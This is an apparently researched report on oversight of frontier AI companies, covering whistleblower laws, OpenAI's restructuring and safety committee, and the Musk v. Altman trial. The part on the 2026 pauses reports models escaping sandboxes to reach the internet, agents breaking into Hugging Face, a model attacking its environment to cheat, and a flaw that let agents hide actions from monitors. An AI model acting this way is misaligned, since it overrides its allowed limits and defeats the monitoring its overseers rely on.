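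If an employee reports to the state that a model could help make a bioweapon, the attorney general's office needs the expertise to understand the claim and test whether it is true. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. But LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the danger breaks no law, so the office may not act even on a correct warning.

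### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. He cited restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements at AI companies as one of his reasons, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It offers no financial reward for reporting, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

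The bill would let workers report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. Workers could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who faced retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. It would fill several of SB 53's largest gaps, though it apparently still wouldn't protect a leak to a newspaper.

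Congress had not passed Grassley's bill by early November 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July, 50 to 46, in a dispute over Iran and military spending. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

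Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship. But the bill has sponsors in both parties who could reintroduce it. A separate House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the protections California already has. One sponsor's office says it would move frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (quoted in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

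### Whether reports have changed decisions

There seems to be no public case of a legally protected report changing an AI company's decision. Outsiders could easily have missed one, because such reports are usually confidential and California's attorney general does not have to publish a first anonymised summary until 2027. The clearest change staff have achieved by speaking out is still OpenAI's retreat on vested equity, which followed leaks to a journalist and came six days after Vox's first article.

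## Nonprofit control of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

Staff warnings are of little use unless someone has the power to act on them. The directors of a charity have final authority over OpenAI, as they did when they dismissed Altman in 2023. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the charity's control, and two state attorneys general did much to preserve it.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

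OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its research needed more money than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's directors controlled. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

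In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business, while the nonprofit held shares and funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October, after news of the plan emerged. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI abandoned that part in May 2025, after Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed it to. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC and own a stake in it, which OpenAI later valued at more than $100 billion.

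The deal, which OpenAI calls a recapitalisation, closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, the business became OpenAI Group PBC, and ordinary shares replaced those with capped returns. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Musk was already opposing it in his lawsuit.

Tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She seems clearly right, but she is comparing the settlement with a weak alternative.

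### What OpenAI promised the two states

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement between his office and the nonprofit. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings separately stated that she did not object to the deal, and her office's announcement lists the commitments she obtained in return. Most of the commitments appear in both the memorandum and the announcement.

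The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of stock called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, only its board can appoint the Group's directors, and the board can also remove them. Both states describe the power to appoint as "sole", but not the power to remove, so other shareholders may also have some say in removals. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or, with some exceptions, give other shares a vote on directors. The Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N stock.

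On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is a large departure from the balancing that a PBC's directors normally do. But the memorandum does not define what counts as a safety issue. For example, when deciding how strongly a chatbot should encourage lonely users to keep talking, the directors could consider profit if they called it a product decision but not if they called it a safety issue.

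The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is older than the agreement. In December 2023, OpenAI published guidelines that let Altman's team decide on releases and the board overrule those decisions, according to Firstpost's *Who's the boss?* (2023). OpenAI set up the first version of the SSC in May 2024, with Altman among its four members, to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). By September 2024, Altman had left the committee, Zico Kolter chaired it, and it could delay a release until the company had addressed its concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

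The memorandum made this company policy a commitment to California and confirmed that the SSC can require safety measures as well as halt a release. The Foundation and the Group must also sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security, and send California a copy. It is unclear from the memorandum whether the SSC must approve each release beforehand or can only object. If its approval is required, the SSC can block a release by doing nothing; otherwise, it has to notice a problem in time to object.

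Kolter has the right to observe meetings of the Group's board and its committees, but another clause may be more useful to him. The Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The clause's drafters seem to have had charitable projects in mind, but the Foundation's mission includes developing AI safely, so the SSC could plausibly use the clause to have engineers check a model without waiting for a report from management.

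| Condition | Who can act on it without a court | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the Group's directors | The Foundation's board | Most of its members also sit on the Group's board |
| Only the mission counts on safety | The Foundation's board, by replacing the Group's directors | The memorandum does not define a safety issue |
| Halting a release | The SSC | It relies on the Group's staff for most of its evidence |
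| Two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | It would be enforcing the rule against itself |
| 21 days' notice to California of major changes | Nobody | Notice is not a veto |
| Information for the SSC's chair | Kolter, by asking | He may not know what to ask for |

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court over any of these conditions. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a critical account, notes that both reserved this right. California and OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle disputes under their memorandum, which lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum. A shareholder with 2% of the Group could sue its directors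 for neglecting the public benefit, but few investors are likely to sue for more caution.

The 21-day notice covers a change of control, a new mission for the Group, a weakening of the Class N rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta's office can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Three weeks is enough to prepare a request for a court order, if the notice is complete. OpenAI must also notify California before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not mention replacing the SSC's chair. Delaware's right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might cover that.

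California's consent also depends on OpenAI's honesty. Bonta's office wrote that it was relying "expressly and solely" on information and representations that OpenAI had asserted were true, and its promise not to object applied only if OpenAI had left out no material fact. An omission would free the state to object, but somebody would have to discover it, and a judge would hesitate to undo a structure into which investors have since put many billions of dollars.

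The Group's senior staff must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not provide for regular meetings with the SSC, which is odd because the SSC is the body that can stop a release. The Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC.

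### Control without a majority of the shares

The Foundation's control does not depend on how much of the Group it owns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% at closing, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The memorandum sets no minimum stake, so the Foundation could own 5% and still appoint every director through its Class N stock.

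The OpenAI Foundation's percentage stake has almost certainly fallen since the restructuring closed. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. If all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake shrank by about a seventh, to roughly 22%. Shares issued to staff or to pay for acquisitions would have reduced it further. This is an estimate, since OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer figure, and articles as late as November 2026 still give the 26% from closing. The company has become more valuable, however, and even a 22% stake would be worth about $190 billion at the March valuation.

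Critics also dispute whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Under the old structure, it would have received all profits above the caps, which could have been enormous if OpenAI succeeded. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI responds that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would have to be worth over $5 trillion for the warrant to pay out.

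The warrant therefore covers the outcome that worried Mowshowitz, but it gives the Foundation nothing extra if the company's shares rise only eightfold. Its value also depends on the number of shares, which OpenAI describes only as "significant additional equity". Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the terms and did not object to them. Her decision is some evidence that the price was defensible, though outsiders cannot check the bank's reasoning.

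The Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to its tax filing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times report on the filing. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. If halting a model cut the Group's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its equity alone, more than 300 times that amount. The Foundation's directors are legally bound to put the mission first, but they are also responsible for a charity whose wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock, so even a director who owns no shares could feel pressure to protect the stock's value.

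### Seven directors on both boards

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors: Altman, Kolter, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. All except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Paul Christiano became the ninth director in September. If nothing else has changed, seven of the nine serve on both boards.

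Seven of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so the Foundation's oversight of that board is mostly those seven people overseeing themselves. If replacing the Group's directors took a simple majority of the Foundation's board, it would require five votes. Kolter and Christiano, who are not on the Group's board, could supply two. At least three more would have to come from people voting against a board on which they sit. They might do so, since directors sometimes turn on colleagues.

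OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success aligned. This has some merit, because a director who attends the Group's meetings knows more about the business than one who reads a summary, and the directors of 2023 suffered badly from not knowing enough. OpenAI also classes everyone who was on the Foundation's board in June, except Altman, as independent, and the memorandum requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent too. However, the Group's board decides for itself who meets that standard, and independence from management does not remove the strain of serving two organisations. Aprill was worried about these directors, who see the profits closely.

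The memorandum addresses divided loyalty by requiring directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, given by outside lawyers and the Group's chief compliance officer. Without the outside lawyers, it would be odd for a charity's directors to learn their duties from an officer of the business the charity supervises.

Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC and cannot serve on the Group's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds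 AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

Christiano's appointment came a few weeks before a deadline. Delaware required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the Group's board within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano and Kolter meet that requirement. Under California's memorandum, at least one "current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair was to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means a director at the deadline. If it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, he does not, and one of the seven should have left the Group's board. There is no public sign that California objects, and a newcomer with no history on the Group's board is arguably the better choice.

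Christiano also joined the SSC. If its other members besides Kolter are still D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, as in 2024, Kolter and Christiano need only one of those three, who all sit on the Group's board, to form a majority. The SSC is therefore considerably more independent than the board that created it. But its powers come from a resolution the full board passed in September 2024. The memorandum entitles California to notice of material changes to those powers but does not expressly give it a veto.

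### How a model reaches the SSC

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on catastrophic risks, sets out how the company decides whether to release a model. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can intervene after that decision.

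The release of Astra shows how much of this path outsiders can see. In August 2026 OpenAI suspected that Astra might be its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and ran more tests. In one, outside the ordinary benchmarks, experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser. It found unknown flaws and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

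OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In tests with prompts designed to defeat them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI announced that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" to allow release, and at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

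A refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one forbidden request in twelve got past the model itself, so the case for release rests partly on the filters and monitors behind it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether these results were enough, so it matters who decided. OpenAI uses "we" throughout its post and does not say who made the decision, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the SSC reviewed the evidence.

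The SSC also depends on the people who produce that evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, the SSC may now get its facts from staff who are closer to the product teams. Outsiders can't easily find out whether this is so, although the SSC could.

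### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI held back its own work three times in two months. The first time was after the July break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

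In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. The company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

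During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily.

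There is no public evidence that the SSC ordered, approved or discussed any of these decisions. OpenAI did not mention the SSC or the board in its account of the August pause and the Astra release, and an employee of the business explained the decision on GPT-6.1. The SSC may well have taken part in private, and someone very likely told Kolter that the company had stopped training its best models.

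The three decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes accept a delay for the sake of safety. They are very weak evidence about the SSC, because management chose to pause without being ordered to. The SSC's authority would be tested if Altman wanted to release a model and the SSC refused. The public might never hear of such a refusal, and the SSC's veto could also prevent releases without being used, since managers who expect a refusal may not ask. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025 because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. "Illusory" is too strong, because two states can ask a court to enforce that control. But nothing OpenAI has published about the pauses provides the evidence Weissman said was missing.

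The summer's events also exposed a possible gap in the SSC's powers. The memorandum expressly lets it halt a release, but neither accident involved one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and the September model got online during research. The SSC could probably also order a pause in training, because it oversees safety practices in model development and its approval right covers the Group's actions on safety. The memorandum does not state this explicitly, though, so managers who wanted to resist could dispute it while training continued.

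Outside testers may ease the SSC's shortage of independent information. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If such testers reported directly to the SSC, it would have a source of information that does not pass through Altman's staff. The annual report that the Group owes the public would be a natural place to disclose whether the SSC has ever required a change to a model.

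### How companies' written commitments compare

Most large AI developers have a document like the Preparedness Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve of these documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, derived 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They made 780 judgments, one for each company on each criterion, and each included a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning, and a suggested improvement.

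The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. Board oversight belongs to the study's governance category, which also covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% in this category, but a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 75%, a much larger gap than in the other categories. Most companies could therefore adopt better governance rules that already exist in the industry.

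The companies did worst on having people whose job is to disagree. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that in many frameworks, companies say only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

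These scores measure companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not match practice. A company could score well by promising a powerful safety committee that it never convenes, while one whose cautious board stops dangerous projects every year could score badly because its framework doesn't mention the board. The criteria also involve judgment and follow a risk management model that SaferAI's own researchers helped write. The study is still useful for finding gaps, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise it never made. Some of OpenAI's strongest promises are in its memorandum with California rather than in a safety framework, so a reader who relied on the Preparedness Framework alone would probably underestimate what the SSC is entitled to do.

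## Musk v. Altman: a lawsuit as a check on leaders

The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring instead of suing to stop it, but Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued. California's attorney general declined to join his lawsuit in April 2025, and Musk continued it after both states had settled. Altman and Greg Brockman faced a jury in Oakland in spring 2026, but the case ended without a decision on whether either had done anything wrong.

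### Who can sue over a charity's purpose

The people a charity is meant to benefit are often too many or too loosely defined to go to court. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust (property given for a particular charitable purpose) in California. The state's Supreme Court then let trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" sue as well, partly because an attorney general cannot practically police every charity alone. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers traced this history in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

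Whether donors should be able to sue is a harder question, because people who give money away no longer own it, and a charity that had to answer to every past donor could spend much of its money on lawyers. An older edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often follow, said that the person who created a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition says that person can. California's courts had already let one donor sue in 2005, after UCLA failed to appoint a qualified person to a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had paid for.

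Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer approach and let Musk sue. OpenAI had objected that he gave the money through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds. Such a fund takes legal ownership of a gift immediately, and the donor can only recommend where it goes. The judge rejected the objection because Musk had recommended OpenAI and the funds had paid it. She reasoned that ruling otherwise would make a large share of charitable gifts much harder to enforce.

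Musk still had to prove that a trust existed. A charitable trust requires an intention to create it, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. A gift to a hospital specifically for medical research creates a trust, but a gift for an organisation's general purposes does not. Musk said he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source, meaning that others could freely use and change it. OpenAI maintained that he had made an ordinary gift.

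Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. When the judge asked why, his lawyer Marc Toberoff replied that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. In March 2025 the judge called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring before trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Most donors would have even less to show a court than Musk, who had years of emails with the founders about what OpenAI was for.

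### What Musk alleged

The most important emails date from 2017, when OpenAI's founders had begun to doubt that donations could pay for the computing power they needed and discussed creating a for-profit company. That September Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to the nonprofit, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman answered the next day: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis.

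Brockman's private notes from that autumn are much less reassuring. After a meeting in November, he wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk and, days later, that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

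These notes are strong evidence of what Brockman was thinking, but weaker evidence about Altman, who did not write them. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read them as showing an intention to deceive, though a jury could also conclude that Brockman was trying to avoid making a false promise. Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission was his first priority, and he and Altman both denied wrongdoing.

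OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary in March 2019, about 18 months after Altman's email. The nonprofit transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the new company. Musk had left the board in February 2018 but kept paying for OpenAI's office space until September 2020.

Musk sued in state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. His claims originally included fraud, which would have required him to prove that Altman and Brockman knowingly deceived him. The judge let the fraud claims proceed in January 2026, but Musk dropped them before the trial, according to Particle's *Musk v. OpenAI Heads to Trial After Judge Narrows Case*. This made the trial less useful as a test of honesty, because under the remaining claims jurors could have found that OpenAI misused Musk's donations even if they thought every assurance he received in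 2017 was sincere.

Three claims reached the jury. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists the defendants to each claim, and *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) gives the cut-off dates.

| Claim | Defendants | What Musk had to prove | Too late if he knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI Foundation | His gifts created a trust, and the defendants broke its terms | August 2021 |
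| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group PBC | They unfairly kept a benefit that came at his expense | August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | It knew of the breach and gave substantial help | November 2021 |

The claim against Microsoft depended on what its executives knew, since a vague suspicion would not have been enough. In 2018 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open project so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". But OpenAI had assured Microsoft in their contracts that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never complained to him about the investments.

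Musk sought up to $134 billion from the defendants, roughly 3,500 times what he had donated, because he was claiming their gains rather than his donations. He wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charity. Fortune (2026) reported that he also wanted the judge to restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. OpenAI called the proposed remedies a "legal ambush" because he had set them out so close to the trial. Altman would have found a removal order harder to reverse than the board's decision in 2023, though no judge could have made OpenAI's staff stay.

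### OpenAI's defence and Musk's bid for control

OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not control the company, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In early 2018 Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, had suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". International Business Times describes an alternative proposal in which he would take a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever rejected both. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted artificial general intelligence to be "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents are".

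Brockman's notes partly support this account. In September 2017 he wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics", and in the same entry he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. He evidently did not want Musk in control, but he was thinking about his own wealth as well as who should govern the technology.

Musk's proposals make it harder to believe that nonprofit status was a fundamental condition for him, and they damage his claim to have been defending a principle. They don't disprove a charitable trust, because he could have wanted a for-profit company under his own control and still have given money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit.

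OpenAI also had evidence that it had kept Musk informed. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, although he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Altman had told Musk that a for-profit company existed, but apparently not how much of OpenAI was moving into it. The draft announcement said investors had been told that they "should never expect a profit", but the company's cap on profits was above $250 billion. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

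### Two contests over credibility

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, built much of his case on Altman's reputation. In sworn testimony, four former directors and executives had questioned Altman's honesty, and Altman had denied trying to deceive the board. In his closing argument, Molo told jurors that "if you don't believe him, they cannot win", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

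Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, described Musk as "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates". She said that every other important witness backed Altman, which is hard to reconcile with the former directors' testimony unless she meant only Altman's account of Musk's donations and the founding years. Musk was sometimes combative when OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined him, and complained that Savitt's questions were "designed to trick me".

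Savitt argued mainly about Musk's motive, telling jurors that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and went to court only after founding a competitor, xAI, in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. In 2025, Musk also led investors who offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports that OpenAI called this a "sham bid" meant to hurt its fundraising, and that the judge let it sue him over the offer. Musk testified that removing the profit motive was important, but he now develops AI at a for-profit company he controls.

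Musk said he sued because "it's not OK to steal a charity". His request that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit supports this explanation, since he would not have kept the money. But his company xAI competes with OpenAI and would have gained a great deal if a judge had removed OpenAI's leaders and unwound the structure through which it raises capital.

### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. Under the verdict form, answering yes to both questions about timing meant that they skipped the rest, including whether anyone had breached a trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk himself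 had acted improperly by hiring away its employees to start a rival.

The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the claim for breach of trust.

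Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered or should have discovered the alleged wrong. He said he realised only in 2022 that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business, but OpenAI offered evidence that he knew by 2021. A FindLaw article says jurors concluded that he had known, but they could have reached the same verdict by deciding only that he should have known.

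Molo had told jurors that OpenAI could not win unless they believed Altman. It won on a question that hardly depended on Altman's word, because the emails and Musk's own public posts were good evidence of what Musk knew. The verdict therefore gives little support to the claim that a jury cleared Altman of dishonesty. It is modest evidence against the claim that OpenAI completely hid its for-profit subsidiary from Musk.

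Time limits on lawsuits serve a purpose, even though Musk dismissed the outcome as "a calendar technicality". As *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026) explains, people make large commitments on the understanding that what they are doing is allowed, and those commitments become harder to undo over time. By the time of the verdict, investors had put well over $100 billion into OpenAI, and two states had accepted its new structure.

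### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Molo planned to ask permission to appeal before the court dealt with the rest of the case, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk should have known is a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

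On 26 May Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second stage on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). OpenAI's counterclaims were also unresolved. In July xAI gave notice that it was appealing another judge's dismissal of its separate trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

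### How well the lawsuit worked as a check

The lawsuit produced far more public evidence about OpenAI's leaders than WilmerHale's review did. Musk's lawyers could obtain documents by court order, question witnesses under oath and use the results in open court. Without the lawsuit, outsiders would probably not have Brockman's notes, the details of Sutskever's memo, or the list of Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee was using some of this evidence before the trial ended. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that OpenAI won but left "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently on the public record.

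That evidence has gaps. Lawyers chose the exhibits to win an argument, and before the trial the judge let both sides keep some documents sealed. She also barred Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher who testified for Musk, from telling jurors that advanced AI might cause human extinction, because she thought it would prejudice them. The case was about what happened to donations from the 2010s, so the court had little reason to ask whether Altman could be trusted with the release of a dangerous model.

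The trial also came late, more than eight years after the emails at the centre of the case and six months after the restructuring had closed. Gonzalez Rogers had sped it up; in 2025 she thought the whole case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. For a donor in Musk's position, suspicion can be enough to start the limitation period but may not be enough to win. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", but some of his best evidence, Brockman's notes, was in private files he could obtain only by suing.

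Few donors could afford such a case, and those who can may want more than the enforcement of a charity's purpose. According to The Ringer (2026), Musk contacted OpenAI's founders about a settlement two days before the trial. When Brockman rebuffed him, Musk reportedly replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". A settlement would have ended Musk's claims before anyone could cross-examine Altman about his honesty in front of a jury. An attorney general can also settle, but has a duty to consider the public that the charity serves.

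## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' votes

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. No charity controls it, so no state attorney general supervises its mission the way the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to choose some of its directors. The trust can now elect most of the board, while the founders hold a majority of the votes on almost everything else that goes to stockholders.

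Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.10 trillion, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, a guide for investors that draws on the final prospectus. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to publish the terms on which the trust and the founders share power. The main terms appear on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October.

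### What the trust can do

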